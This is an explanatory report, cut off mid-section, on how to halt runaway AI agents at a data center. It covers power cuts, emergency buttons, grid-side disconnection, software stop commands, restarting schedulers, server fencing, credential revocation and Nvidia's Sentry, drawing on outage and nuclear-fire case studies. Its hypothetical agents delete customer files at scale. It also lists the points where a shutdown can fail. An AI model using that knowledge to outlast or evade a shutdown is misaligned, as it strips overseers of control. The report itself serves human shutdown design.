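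A server's own power supply typically stores enough charge for about 20 milliseconds. The UPS takes over within that time, so the servers never lose power and the agents don't pause. By 12:01 the generators are powering the servers and the cooling system, and recharging the batteries. The agents can keep running for as long as fuel trucks keep arriving. Without deliveries, the tanks run out at noon on Wednesday. The batteries then power the servers for another five minutes, and the last agent stops at about 12:05, two days after the company asked for the cut.

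If a technician first blocks the generators from starting, the batteries are the only backup, and the servers stop at 12:05 on Monday. If technicians also open the output and bypass breakers of every UPS, the servers stop at noon. At 1,000 files a minute, the agents would delete 5,000 customer files during the five minutes on batteries and nearly 2.9 million during the two days on diesel.

Diesel matters most because it holds almost all of the stored energy. Running 30 MW of servers for five minutes takes 2.5 megawatt-hours, and running them for 48 hours takes 1,440, nearly 600 times as much.

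Blocking the generators and waiting for the batteries to run down stops most of the cooling immediately, while the chips keep producing heat. The chips would probably slow down or switch themselves off before they were damaged, but opening the UPS outputs first and leaving the cooling on is safer.

### The July 2024 event in Virginia

Data centers in northern Virginia have gone through the first minutes of this timeline several times by accident. At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, according to NERC, a lightning arrester (a device that diverts surges to the ground) failed on a 230,000-volt line and short-circuited it. Protective equipment disconnected the line within a fraction of a second. Because such faults are often temporary, automatic controls at each end of the line then try to reconnect it. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another short circuit. The area's voltage dipped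 six times in 82 seconds, each time for 42 to 66 milliseconds, falling to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

About 1,500 MW of data center load left the grid when the data centers' own controls, not a utility breaker, moved it to backup power. A battery UPS normally returns its servers to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But many of the sites had a control that counts disturbances. Typically, if it detects three within a minute, it moves the site to backup power and keeps it there until a person reconnects it by hand. The third voltage dip came about 16 seconds after the first. Roughly 1,260 MW dropped off at that moment and did not return for hours.

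This caused little trouble for the grid. Its frequency rose slightly and settled within about four minutes, though operators had to bring the voltage down from 7 percent above normal. A larger event followed on July 22, 2026. PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, reported that a line failure in northern Virginia at 7:56 a.m. caused 2,970 MW of data center load to transfer to backup power. The sudden loss of demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to transfer. PJM put the overall loss at about 3,800 MW, or nearly 4 percent of the demand on its system, and brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes.

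In both events, the sites lost or rejected grid power and switched to their own, as a modern data center would if the utility opened its breaker. For several hours on the evening of July 10, the utility could have opened the breakers to many of those sites without stopping any servers, because the sites were no longer drawing power through them.

The second wave in 2026 also suggests that disconnecting several large sites at once is risky. The voltage rise could push neighboring data centers onto their generators, including data centers not targeted for shutdown. An authority could reduce that risk by disconnecting the sites in stages, but some of the AI would then run longer.

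### What a complete cut requires

Opening the UPS output and bypass breakers stops most of the computing, but the building still has power, so anyone who closes those breakers can restart the servers. A lasting cut requires disconnecting every power source and keeping it disconnected, which takes seven steps at the Ohio site.

| Step | Why it is necessary | Does it depend on a single device or circuit? |
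|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the output and bypass breakers of every UPS on both paths | Stops most servers while the cooling still runs | Yes, if one trip circuit operates all the breakers |
| 2. Disconnect any batteries in the racks | They supply the servers from beyond the UPS breakers | Yes, if one control signal reaches all the racks; otherwise someone must visit each rack |
| 3. Stop the generators and block them from starting | They start automatically when the grid fails | Yes, if one controller commands them all; no, if each has its own stop button |
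| 4. Shut down any on-site turbines | They can run without the grid | Yes, if there is one turbine controller and no manual fuel valve |
| 5. Open the breakers on both utility lines | Removes the grid supply | Each line depends on its own breaker, with the utility's breaker upstream as a second chance |
| 6. Turn off automatic transfer and lock the breakers open | The transfer controller might otherwise reconnect a supply | Yes, the controller, unless the locks physically hold the breakers open |
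| 7. Measure the current at the racks | Confirms that the servers have stopped | Yes, if every meter reports through one monitoring system |

If someone opens the utility breakers before blocking the generators, the generators start, and technicians then have to shut down engines that are already running.

Every UPS breaker on both paths has to open. If the bypass or output breaker on a single 5 MW unit jams closed, up to a sixth of the servers can keep running. Technicians can also cut that power at the breakers in the distribution units, but there are more of them, and someone has to know which ones the jammed unit feeds.

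Local controls remove most of the single points of failure in the table. A technician can press the stop button on each generator even if the shared controller has failed. This takes longer and needs more people, and the technician has to be able to reach the machines.

### The emergency power off button

An emergency power off (EPO) control cuts power to the equipment in a computer room or a whole building with one action, usually the press of a button near the exit. This opens breakers at the UPSs and distribution units and often stops the room's air conditioning. The generators may still start, but the open breakers keep their electricity from reaching the servers. A well-designed EPO therefore combines the first two steps on the list and makes the rest less urgent.

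The button is also a single point of failure, because everything it does commonly runs through one control circuit, which may operate shunt trips.

EPO buttons exist mainly for firefighters, who need to know that cables and equipment are dead before they go in with water. The main US requirement comes from Article 645 of the National Electrical Code, a model code that most states adopt as law. Article 645 does not require every data center to have an EPO button, though it is commonly believed to. It lets designers of computer rooms use more relaxed wiring methods, for example for cables under a raised floor, if they meet a set of conditions. One condition is a means of disconnecting all the electronic equipment in the room, or in a designated zone of it. Another is a similar means of disconnecting the air conditioning that serves the room and closing its fire dampers. A single control may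 do both.

Authorized staff and emergency responders must be able to reach the controls readily in a fire. The controls must also disconnect the battery of any UPS inside the room from its load. Article 645 exempts only backup sources of 750 volt-amperes or less. The rack-level units that NERC describes are four or five times that size, so an EPO that opens the distribution units but leaves those batteries connected would not meet the requirement.

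A company can avoid installing the button in two ways. It can wire the room under the code's ordinary rules and forgo the permissions in Article 645, which are conditional on having a disconnecting means. Or it can claim an exception for critical operations data systems, which the code defines to include systems that must run continuously for business continuity. An AI service with paying customers could plausibly qualify. The exception requires an approved procedure for cutting the power and airflow, qualified staff available at all hours to help emergency responders do so, smoke detection, and suitable fire suppression.

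Many operators prefer not to have an emergency power-off button because it defeats all of their redundancy. A visitor who mistakes it for a door release can stop every server in the room. Operators who have to keep the button often put it under a cover or require a second action to trigger it. Both measures make accidents less likely, but they also slow down a genuine shutdown a little.

Removing the button takes away the only control that could stop a whole room in one action, so the site has to rely on people working through something like the seven steps above. The written procedure that the exception requires would be a good start, but it is meant to make one room safe in a fire. It need not cover how to keep the same model from restarting elsewhere in the building.

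### Cutting the supply from the grid side

A government or grid operator that wants to stop a data center without going inside can only use the utility's breakers. Texas has written detailed rules for using them, though for a different purpose. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, expected demand to grow by 130 to 150 gigawatts by 2030. According to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), that was almost double the grid's 2024 peak of 86 gigawatts. The legislature responded with Senate Bill 6, which took effect on June 20, 2025 (Balch & Bingham, *Texas SB 6 Overhauls Rules for Large Energy Loads in ERCOT*, 2025).

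The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) covers customers with new or expanded connections of 75 MW or more at one site, unless regulators choose a lower threshold. It requires them to tell their utility about any backup generation that can serve at least half of the site's demand. In a grid emergency, once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market, it may have the utility order a customer with such backup generation either to start its generators or to reduce its load. A data center can therefore comply by starting its generators and keeping all its servers running.

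Another provision comes closer to an off-switch. For customers connected to high-voltage transmission lines after December 31, 2025, utilities must have a protocol for cutting their load when ERCOT sheds demand to protect the grid. The utility must install the necessary equipment before connecting the customer. The provision exempts certain critical industrial and natural gas facilities. A separate program pays large customers to reduce demand voluntarily, but it gives them at least 24 hours' notice, so it would be useless in most AI emergencies.

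The Public Utility Commission of Texas has been turning the law into detailed rules. E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* reports that the commission voted 5–0 in July 2026 to require data centers to stay connected through brief disturbances, to make events like those in Virginia less likely. ERCOT could order sites that trip anyway to disconnect. DiGangi's (2026) *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* reports that on September 18 the commission adopted standards for connecting large loads, after dropping a non-refundable fee and relaxing some deadlines. In August, the governor had paused new data center connections while the state audited the queue.

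The commission's most concrete requirement so far applies to a 260 MW AI data center beside a wind farm. An order of July 23, 2026 requires the data center to be able to cut its full load within 30 minutes in a grid emergency, by physically opening a breaker if necessary, according to the trade news site Utility Dive. ERCOT should give an hour's notice when possible, and the operator may commit to a ten-minute response. Crusoe, the developer, and Ensign, the intended operator, argued that taking the whole site offline was disproportionate. The commission rejected this because it wanted the wind farm's output available to the grid in an emergency.

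The order may make the data center harder to shut down. Chris Talley, co-founder of the company GridTracker, wrote that building a data center this way "essentially requires full backup capacity", meaning enough generation to run the site off the grid for a meaningful period. He called this an untested assumption, but a company that expects the state to cut its grid supply has a good reason to buy generators.

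Texas also allows ERCOT to invoke these powers only for a shortage of electricity. If faulty AI agents were deleting files while the grid had enough power, an official who wanted to use the breaker and the protocol against them would need some other legal authority.

Outside Texas, regulators are still deciding which customers to disconnect first in a shortage. PJM, whose territory includes most of Ohio, proposed that large new users secure extra power or lose their supply before others. Federal regulators rejected that part of the plan and left the choice to the states, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. CBS News' *Pennsylvania Utility Commission one step closer to increasing consumer protections* describes a later, tentative order in Pennsylvania. Under that order, new data centers without enough power of their own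 would be among the first to lose supply, and utilities could not list them as critical loads. The state's utility commission expects to issue a final order at the end of January.

### Whether pulling the plug is easy

Vermeer told USA Today that stopping AI in one building could be "trivially easy." This is supported by *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a paper by three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organization that studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper's readiness table gives restrictions at the data center level the highest grade, meaning no technological hurdles remain, but gives only the middle grade to identifying which data centers need monitoring.

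Every step of completely cutting a data center's power uses breakers, valves and stop buttons that electricians have understood for decades, and a technician can operate most of them by hand. At a site with diesel generators, even the crude approach of opening the utility breakers and turning back fuel trucks works after two days, when the generators run out of fuel.

But how easy this is depends on who is cutting the power. Ohio staff who have an up-to-date wiring diagram and have practiced the procedure could probably stop the servers within minutes. An official who controls only the utility breakers would have to wait for the fuel to run out. If the site has gas turbines on a pipeline, that wait might last indefinitely unless the gas supplier also closed its valve. Vermeer acknowledged part of this difference when he said that government personnel would find it harder than the AI's operator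 to use a kill switch quickly and with good reason.

His example of pulling a plug fits a single server better than a data center. The closest equivalent for a data center is opening the utility breaker, which does the least to stop the computers. Neither Vermeer nor the MIRI researchers list the steps of a complete power cut or cite a case where someone timed one at a working AI site. Their claim is reasonable for a cooperative operator with a prepared team, but much too optimistic for anyone acting from outside the site.

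Backup supplies also complicate one of MIRI's suggestions for a worse emergency, in which an AI has spread to large numbers of personal computers. The researchers suggest studying whether authorities could shut down parts of the electrical grid, though they doubt that stopping such an AI is feasible. A regional blackout would turn off desktop computers at once and laptops within hours, but the region's data centers have generators and full fuel tanks, so they would be among the last computers still running.

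## Stopping AI through software and networks

An engineer can stop the AI with a software command, without anyone opening a breaker. She can stop one model while the rest of the building keeps running, and she can reach sites in Ohio, Dublin and Osaka from the same desk. But her command gets through only if several other services are working, and all three sites may depend on the same services.

### The path of a stop command

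The engineer at the imagined company first opens the control plane's web page. Her laptop looks up the page's address in the Domain Name System (DNS), which converts names into the numerical addresses computers use. An identity service checks her password and the code on her phone, then confirms that she has permission to stop the model. The network carries her command to the control plane, which writes "run no copies of this model" into a configuration database and sends that entry to each site.

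At each site, a scheduler, the program that decides which server runs which job, reads the new entry. It sends an order to a small supervising program on every server, which ends the model's processes. Confirmation that the processes have ended returns by the same route.

| Shared service | What it does for the stop command | What happens if it fails | A way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name resolution | Finds the control plane's address | The laptop can't reach the control plane, and many internal tools fail too | A stored list of numerical addresses |
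| Identity | Checks who is giving the command | Nobody can log in | An emergency account that each site can verify by itself |
| Configuration | Copies the new entry to every site | The servers follow the last entry they received | A command given directly to each site's scheduler |
| Network | Carries all of the above | The servers keep running out of reach | An out-of-band network (a separate one for managing equipment), or a technician on site |

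These services also depend on each other. The laptop must look up the identity service's name, so a DNS failure can block logins even when the identity service is working. An engineer at home cannot use the emergency account if the network is down.

The shutdown order also matters. If the login service runs on the same Ohio servers as the model and the engineer cuts off Ohio first, she may lock herself out of Dublin and Osaka while agents there are still deleting files. Either she should shut down Ohio last, or the company should keep the login service on separate machines.

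A failure anywhere on this path leaves the model running, as a cut wire does with a shunt trip.

### Why stopped jobs start again

Schedulers restart stopped jobs to keep a set number of copies of a program running. An operator chooses the number, and the scheduler starts or ends copies whenever the actual count differs from it. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source scheduler, works this way. If the target is 200 copies and an engineer ends one, Kubernetes starts another, often within seconds.

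She therefore has to change the target to zero, and the change lasts only until something overwrites it. Many companies keep their intended settings in a central repository and run software that regularly reapplies them to undo mistakes. That software would change her zero back to the repository's 200. A colleague who releases an unrelated update could also restore the 200 without noticing. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* warns that replicated containers (packages holding a program and the software it needs) may restart elsewhere after a site closes.

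When a server loses contact with the control plane, Kubernetes by default waits about five minutes and then starts replacement copies on other servers. The isolated server keeps running its own copies because it has received no order to stop. The company is then running more copies than it asked for, and setting the target to zero does not stop the isolated ones until the connection returns.

Industrial shutdowns stay in effect until someone resets them by hand. The company can do the same in software by keeping a stop record for each model, separate from the target. While the record is set, the scheduler does not start the model, whatever the target is. Only a named person can clear the record, and the settings software and release system do not have permission to do so. The record has to be stored on disk because a power cut would erase one held only in memory.

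The company can also withdraw the servers' permission to read the model's stored weights, the numbers that training produced, so that a restarted process can't load them. This doesn't affect copies already in memory, which the engineer still has to end.

The designers also have to decide what a scheduler does when it can't read the stop record. Refusing to start the model is safer, but then a fault in the record's database keeps the scheduler from replacing copies that crash, and the service gradually loses capacity. Starting the model anyway protects customers from that fault, but lets the model come back after a real stop whenever the database is down.

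### Facebook, October 4, 2021

Facebook lost its network and most of the tools for repairing it at the same time. Facebook (2021) traced the outage to the system that manages the capacity of its backbone, the tens of thousands of miles of fiber linking its data centers. During routine maintenance, someone issued a command that was meant to measure the available capacity but disconnected the backbone instead. Facebook had software to block dangerous commands, but a bug kept it from blocking this one.

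Traffic collapsed at about 15:39 UTC, according to BTW Media's *Meta's six-hour disappearance*. To isolate servers with bad connections, Facebook had each DNS server withdraw the routes that the rest of the internet used to find it whenever it could not reach the data centers. When the backbone went down, all the DNS servers withdrew their routes, so nobody could reach them even though they were still working. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* compared the outage, as seen from outside, to someone pulling the cables from all the data centers at once.

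During Facebook's 2021 outage, the internal tools that engineers would normally have used depended on the network that had failed (Engineering Playbook, *Facebook 2021*). The out-of-band network was down too. An employee told NBC News that there was "no internal tooling" and that people were just standing around (reprinted in CircleID, *Numerous lessons we can learn from the Facebook outage and its mistakes*, 2021).

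Facebook sent engineers to the data centers. Security slowed them down, because the buildings are hard to enter and the routers are hard to modify even with physical access. Recovery began at around 21:00 UTC, according to Engineering Playbook, and the outage lasted almost six hours, according to ThousandEyes' *4 reasons Facebook went down so badly last week*.

Facebook's data centers still had power even though the service appeared to users to be switched off. If one of them had been running a harmful model, engineers could not have stopped it remotely for much of the afternoon. The imagined company's out-of-band network is a separate channel only if it has its own connections, address list and logins. Someone near each site also needs a key to the building and permission to use it. This weakens security, because the same locks keep intruders away from the routers.

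### Google Cloud, June 12, 2025

Google had prepared an emergency off switch for the code that failed, but still needed about 40 minutes to apply it everywhere. The code was part of Service Control, which checks requests to Google Cloud against customers' quotas and policies. According to a copy of Google's incident report published by Ventrata, a Google customer, on May 29 engineers added a feature for extra quota checks. They released it region by region, but the faulty part never ran during the release because no existing policy used it. They included a "red button" to turn that part off, but not proper error handling or a feature flag, which lets engineers switch on new code for a small group first.

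At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, a policy change containing blank fields entered the system. The change spread worldwide within seconds, according to Google's report, as quoted by Willison (2025). In every region, Service Control read the blank fields and crashed, then restarted, read them again and crashed again.

Engineers were working on the Google Cloud outage within two minutes and found the cause within ten, according to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*. The red button was ready to roll out after about 25 minutes and in place everywhere by 40. BTW Media's *One policy, every region* fairly objects that engineers had to distribute the button through the failing system, so it was not an isolated control already in place.

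Smaller regions then began to recover. Elsewhere, many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database they all read from. BestHub attributes this to the lack of randomized delays between restart attempts. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), which reproduces Google's status updates, says the outage began at 10:51 a.m. and lasted 7 hours and 27 minutes. Google took about an hour to post its first public notice because, as BTW Media reports, the status page depended on the cloud that had failed.

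The imagined company's agents delete 1,000 files a minute, so customers would lose 40,000 files if stopping the agents took 40 minutes. About 30 of Google's 40 minutes came after engineers knew the cause. The imagined company could save most of that time by installing the stop function on every server beforehand, so that it only has to send a short signal in an emergency. It should also host the page that confirms the stop somewhere else.

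### Cloudflare, December 5, 2025

Cloudflare's servers stand between websites and their visitors and filter out attacks. On December 5, 2025, its engineers used a kill switch as their written procedure required, and the switch caused an outage (Cloudflare, 2025).

The engineers increased how much of each incoming request the servers held in memory, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, to protect customers against a newly disclosed vulnerability. While releasing that change gradually, they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool that day, so they turned it off through the global configuration system, which sends changes to the whole fleet within seconds rather than gradually.

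The tool was a set of test rules that a higher rule called with an action named "execute." Engineers had used the kill switch several times, though never on a rule with that action. The switch correctly skipped the rule, but because of a mistake that had been in the code for years, a later step still tried to read the rule's results and failed when there were none.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
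| 08:47 | The configuration change begins to spread |
| 08:48 | The change has reached the whole network |
| 08:50 | Automated alerts lead Cloudflare to declare an incident |
| 09:11 | Engineers reverse the change |
| 09:12 | All traffic is back |

For about 25 minutes, websites that accounted for roughly 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors to nearly every request. Only customers who used a particular set of rules on Cloudflare's older software lost service. The newer version, written in a programming language with stricter checks, did not fail.

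Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) classifies the outage as harm caused by a system built to improve reliability. The outage also shows how little a record of successful use can prove, since the switch had worked on every type of rule anyone had tried before. The imagined company might likewise test its stop command every month on a model that answers questions, and use it on agents for the first time during an emergency.

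Cloudflare's bug stopped traffic that should have continued. If a bug made a stop command crash the AI servers instead of shutting them down cleanly, the AI would still stop, provided nothing restarted the servers. But a bug in the same rarely used code could just as easily make the servers ignore the command.

Cloudflare's remedies also need some adaptation for emergency stops. The company plans to release configuration changes gradually, with health checks, and its "Code Orange: Fail Small" plan, published two weeks later, gave this work priority over everything else (Cloudflare, 2025). Gradual release is right for routine changes, but an emergency stop has to reach every server quickly. The company could release the code for the stop slowly, test it on each type of job, and keep the fast route for the signal that activates it.

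Cloudflare also wants its servers to fall back on a known good configuration, or let traffic through unscored, when a configuration file is corrupt. This keeps websites online, but a server that treated a corrupt stop record the same way would keep running the model.

### Fencing a server that does not respond

Suppose the stop command goes to 2,000 servers in Osaka and 1,950 confirm that the model has stopped. The other 50 might have crashed, or they might still be running the model with a broken network connection. Engineers who build clusters, groups of computers that share work, handle this with a procedure called fencing. They force an unresponsive computer off, or cut it off from shared resources, and confirm that it is off or cut off.

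Clusters need fencing to protect data. Two computers might share a disk, with one writing to it and the other standing by. If the standby takes over while the original is still alive, both write to the disk and corrupt it. In a typical cluster, fencing proceeds as follows:

1. The computers exchange short "heartbeat" messages, perhaps once a second. One computer's messages stop.
2. After a set delay, the remaining computers check that they form a majority. Without this check, two halves of a divided cluster could each switch the other off.
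3. One of them sends a power-off command to a device that controls the unresponsive computer's electricity.
4. The device cuts the power, and the cluster checks that the power is off.
5. Only then does another computer take over the disk and the work.
6. If the check fails, the cluster tries another method. If every method fails, it leaves the work stopped and waits for a person.

The device in the third step is often a management controller, a small computer on the server's main board with its own network connection. It can switch the server off even when the main processor has frozen, but it usually draws its electricity from the server's own power supplies. If the server loses all power, the controller stops working too, and the cluster doesn't move the work because it can't confirm that the server is off. If only the controller breaks, the server keeps running and the cluster can't switch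 it off. The cluster gets no reply in either case, so it can't distinguish between them. A controller that is the only fencing device is therefore a single point of failure.

The usual remedy is a second shutdown method that doesn't draw power from the server. Data centers can buy rack power strips with sockets that operators can switch on and off over the network. The strip gets its power upstream of the server, so it still works when the server's management controller has failed.

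If a server has two power cords, the cluster has to have its sockets on supply A and supply B off at the same time. If the cluster turns A off and on again before turning off B, the server runs on B and then on A without ever stopping, yet both sockets would report that they had switched correctly. A wrong entry in the list of sockets is just as bad, because the cluster may cut power to a healthy machine and record the dangerous one as off.

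The management controllers and the power strips may also share one network switch, and its failure would disable both methods. A hardware watchdog can restart a server without a command over the network. The server resets the watchdog's timer only while it is in contact with the majority of the cluster. If it loses contact, it stops resetting the timer, and the timer forces a restart after, say, 10 seconds. The other computers wait 20 seconds before taking over.

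| Fencing method | Where its electricity comes from | What can defeat it | How the cluster knows it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management controller | Usually the server's own power supplies | A dead controller or an unplugged management cable | The controller reports that the power is off, if it can still reply |
| Switched sockets on both supplies | The supplies feeding the rack | A socket stuck on, a wrong entry in the list, or a failed management network | Each socket reports its own state, which proves nothing about a server plugged in elsewhere |
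| Watchdog | The server | A faulty or disabled timer | It only waits, and assumes the timer worked |

Some clusters fence a computer by blocking its access to the shared disk while leaving it switched on. This protects the data, but a model already loaded into memory can keep running.

The company could use the power methods on its 50 unresponsive servers in Osaka, but it would have to set the stop record first, because an ordinary cluster restarts a computer's work on another one after confirming that the first is off. Any watchdog would also have to leave the servers off instead of restarting them.

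### What an agent leaves behind

Ending an agent's process leaves its permissions in place. The agents that deleted customers' files held credentials for mailboxes and file stores, and another program with those credentials can keep using them. Tasks in a queue will still run when the next worker program collects them, and a copy of the agent on a customer's laptop may not depend on the company's servers. Gulf News gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, so staff have to find out whether it is still pending.

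Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, issued interim advice on August 20, 2026, after several incidents of unintended activity by AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that organizations should be able to halt autonomous activity immediately, if necessary by restricting the agents' network access and their communication with the infrastructure running the model. Gulf News contrasts this with only stopping the agent's own processes. Cutting an agent off from its model prevents it from getting new decisions, while cutting it off from the network prevents it from carrying out the decisions it already has, except on the machine where it is running.

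The NCSC also recommends separating the agents, their supporting systems and the servers running the model where possible, which gives operators distinct connections to cut. It advises blocking all connections by default and allowing only the necessary ones. According to DIGIT, the NCSC prefers an isolated environment for particularly risky work, with tools and information downloaded in advance. An agent in such an environment has no outside connection to cut.

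Credentials are harder, because the company has to know which ones exist. The NCSC counts API keys (codes that let one program use another), OAuth grants (permission to use an account without its password), SSH keys (for logging in to servers) and open sessions as part of an agent's potential "blast radius." Each behaves differently when someone revokes it:

- **API key:** It stops working once the service that issued it deletes it, provided the service checks its records on every request.
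- **OAuth grant:** Revoking it prevents renewal, but an access token already issued may remain valid until it expires, often up to an hour later.
- **SSH key:** An administrator has to remove it from every server that accepts it, and connections already open can survive the removal.
- **Open session:** It may continue after a password change unless the service ends it separately.

With 2,000 agents holding three credentials each, the engineer would have 6,000 to revoke, many of them at other companies. The NCSC recommends short-lived credentials, which reduce that number because they expire on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* describes earlier advice to withdraw elevated access as soon as each task is complete, which leaves less to revoke in an emergency.

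Giving every agent its own identity helps too. If an agent uses an employee's login, the engineer can't cut off the agent without locking out the employee. Speaking to IT Brew, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommended separate identities and a gateway that handles all the agents' requests. If the gateway also holds the credentials and adds them to each request, the agents never have them, and the engineer can block all 6,000 agents by closing the gateway. A complete breakdown of the gateway would also block them, but a fault is dangerous if it cuts the engineer off from the controls while the gateway keeps forwarding requests.

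A-Team Insight adds frozen task queues and blocked tool permissions to the necessary controls. Freezing a queue is better than emptying it because staff will need to see what the agents were about to do. For the imagined company, a sensible order would be to close the gateway, cut the connection to the model, freeze the queues, and then end the processes. Closing the gateway stops the agents from acting, so the remaining steps can take a few minutes longer.

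None of these measures can recall an email or restore a file. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from several government agencies, goes further than the NCSC's August advice by recommending that agents be used only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

### Nvidia's Sentry

The chipmaker Nvidia has put some of these controls on a separate processor. In September 2026 it announced Sentry, software that monitors AI agents and can cut them off. Sentry runs on the BlueField-4, a processor that handles a server's network traffic. NVIDIA (2026) describes it as isolated from the host, the computer where the agent runs, so that it can be trusted even if the host's software can't.

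In Nvidia's reference design, the BlueField-4 sits on the agent's only path to the model. A component called DOCA Tower decrypts the agent's traffic and checks each request against the operator's rules. Another, DOCA Argus, inspects the memory the agent runs in for signs that someone has altered its software. Sentry can therefore compare what the agent sends with what is happening on the machine, without relying on the agent's reports. It also keeps tamper-evident records for investigators.

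Unlike an ordinary stop command, Sentry doesn't need the host's cooperation, so it could isolate an agent on a server whose supervising program has frozen. It can also act on a rule without waiting for an engineer to log in. NVIDIA, the manufacturer, claims that Sentry quarantines agents within milliseconds, but that can only describe the time after Sentry has detected a problem.

The outcome at the imagined company would depend on detection. Its agents had permission to delete files, so a rule about which files they could open would not have stopped them, though a limit on deletions per minute might have. Nvidia also offers AI models that monitor agents for changes in behavior. These could catch a sudden wave of deletions even if no rule covered it, but they might also interrupt legitimate work.

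Sentry is isolated from the host's software, but its processor probably still shares the server's power, as a management controller does. That matters less here, because if the processor on the only path to the model loses power, the agent should lose the model as well. Faulty rules are a greater concern, because an operator who sends the same rules to every BlueField-4 could leave every agent unrestricted or quarantine them all.

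Sentry, which is part of the reference design, also requires supported hardware, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026). Nvidia's companion software, OpenShell, which restricts the files and networks an agent can use, runs on other processors too. A company with older servers can therefore adopt the software restrictions, but would have to buy new hardware to get the independent stop.

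## Fire, flood and severed cables

Sentry's processor works independently of the host's software, but it is in the same building as the servers it monitors, and so are most of the breakers and buttons that could stop them. A fire in that building is a good reason to switch everything off, but it can also destroy the equipment needed to do so.

A spare cable helps little if it lies beside the main one, as with the two cables in one duct outside Osaka. Engineers guard against this with physical separation, placing channels far enough apart, or behind strong enough walls, that one event is unlikely to reach them all.

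### Browns Ferry, 1975

On March 22, 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama was using a lit candle to look for air leaks when the flame ignited a temporary polyurethane seal around some cables that passed through a wall, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The wall separated the Unit 1 reactor building from the cable spreading room, which was directly below the control room that Units 1 and 2 shared. The NRC's *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant* (1975) explains that the plant was designed to have a slight difference in air pressure across the wall, and the resulting draft pulled the flame into the seal.

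The Browns Ferry fire started at about 12:20 p.m., according to the NRC's *Cable Tray Fire Causes Extensive Damage at Browns Ferry*. About 20 minutes later, operators noticed controls and instruments behaving strangely, especially those of the emergency cooling systems. They shut down the reactor at 12:51. At 12:54 they lost the electrical boards that powered reactor cooling systems. At 1:00 the main steam valves closed automatically, which cut the reactor off from the condenser that normally absorbed its heat and from the turbines that drove its feedwater pumps.

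The fire damaged power and control cables for the safety systems and their backups. Unit 1 lost all of its emergency core cooling systems and Unit 2 lost most of them, according to *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016).

The shutdown worked. In this type of reactor the control rods go in when their control circuits lose current, so a burned wire tends to stop the chain reaction. But, as at Fukushima, the fuel still needed cooling, and most of the cooling systems needed intact cables. Operators improvised with pumps meant for ordinary operation to keep the fuel covered with water.

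The fire, which disabled backup safety systems, burned for about seven hours, partly because people hesitated to put water on electrical equipment. Regulators had feared that water would cause short circuits and disable those same systems, so they encouraged plants to install carbon dioxide extinguishers instead. The spreading room had a carbon dioxide system but no fire hoses. The NRC's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013) concludes that early use of water would have significantly reduced the length of the fire, the damage and the difficulty of shutting down safely.

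### The separation rules

*Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (Collins, Levine and colleagues, 1976) set out the lessons for the commission, which then wrote new fire rules. The best known are in Appendix R to Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations. They require that one complete set of the systems needed to reach and hold hot shutdown, called a train, stay free of fire damage. In hot shutdown, the chain reaction has stopped but the reactor is still hot.

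The NRC lists three acceptable ways to separate two trains:

- a barrier between them that resists fire for three hours
- 20 feet of distance, with fire detectors and automatic fire suppression
- a one-hour barrier, with fire detectors and automatic fire suppression

The 20 feet must be horizontal, with nothing combustible in between. A gap or a thin wall only delays a fire, so a plant that relies on either also needs equipment to detect and fight the fire in the meantime.

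A three-hour barrier may be adequate even though the Browns Ferry fire burned for seven hours. The rating comes from a furnace test that is more severe than many real fires, and the Browns Ferry fire would have been shorter if someone had used water early.

Some areas of a plant can't meet these conditions, such as a cable spreading room, where the plant's cables converge. Where fire protection can't ensure a safe shutdown, Appendix R, in the copy published by CustomsMobile, requires an "alternative or dedicated" means of shutting down. This is typically a panel elsewhere in the plant that lets operators run a few essential pumps and valves without using the cables in the burning area.

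The rules took effect on February 17, 1981. Plants licensed before 1979 had to comply with the separation requirements even if regulators had already approved a different arrangement. Owners had to reassess every area outside the reactor's containment where a single fire could reach both trains. The reassessment also had to cover ordinary circuits that could interfere with the safety equipment.

They also had to consider three kinds of electrical damage, which the NRC calls open circuits, shorts to ground and hot shorts. An open circuit is a broken wire. A short to ground happens when a bare wire touches grounded metal, such as the cable tray. In a hot short, a wire that has lost its insulation touches a live one and picks up its voltage, which can start a pump or move a valve without any command.

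Hot shorts can defeat a de-energize-to-trip design because a live neighboring wire may keep powering an undervoltage release after someone presses the button. The company can avoid most of this risk by running the stop circuit in its own metal conduit, away from other live wires.

Data center designers already know how to separate cables. At the imagined company's Ohio site, power paths A and B probably run through different rooms, because customers expect the service to survive a fire in either room. Customers have much less reason to ask about the wires that open the breakers, so those could easily share a single tray.

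### Qantas Flight 32

The crew of Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380, lost every means of stopping one of its engines even though engineers had separated the aircraft's control wiring. On November 4, 2010, the aircraft was climbing out of Singapore with 469 people aboard when a turbine disc burst in engine 2, the inner engine on the left wing. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the burst to an oil pipe whose wall was too thin. The pipe cracked, and the leaking oil caught fire inside the engine.

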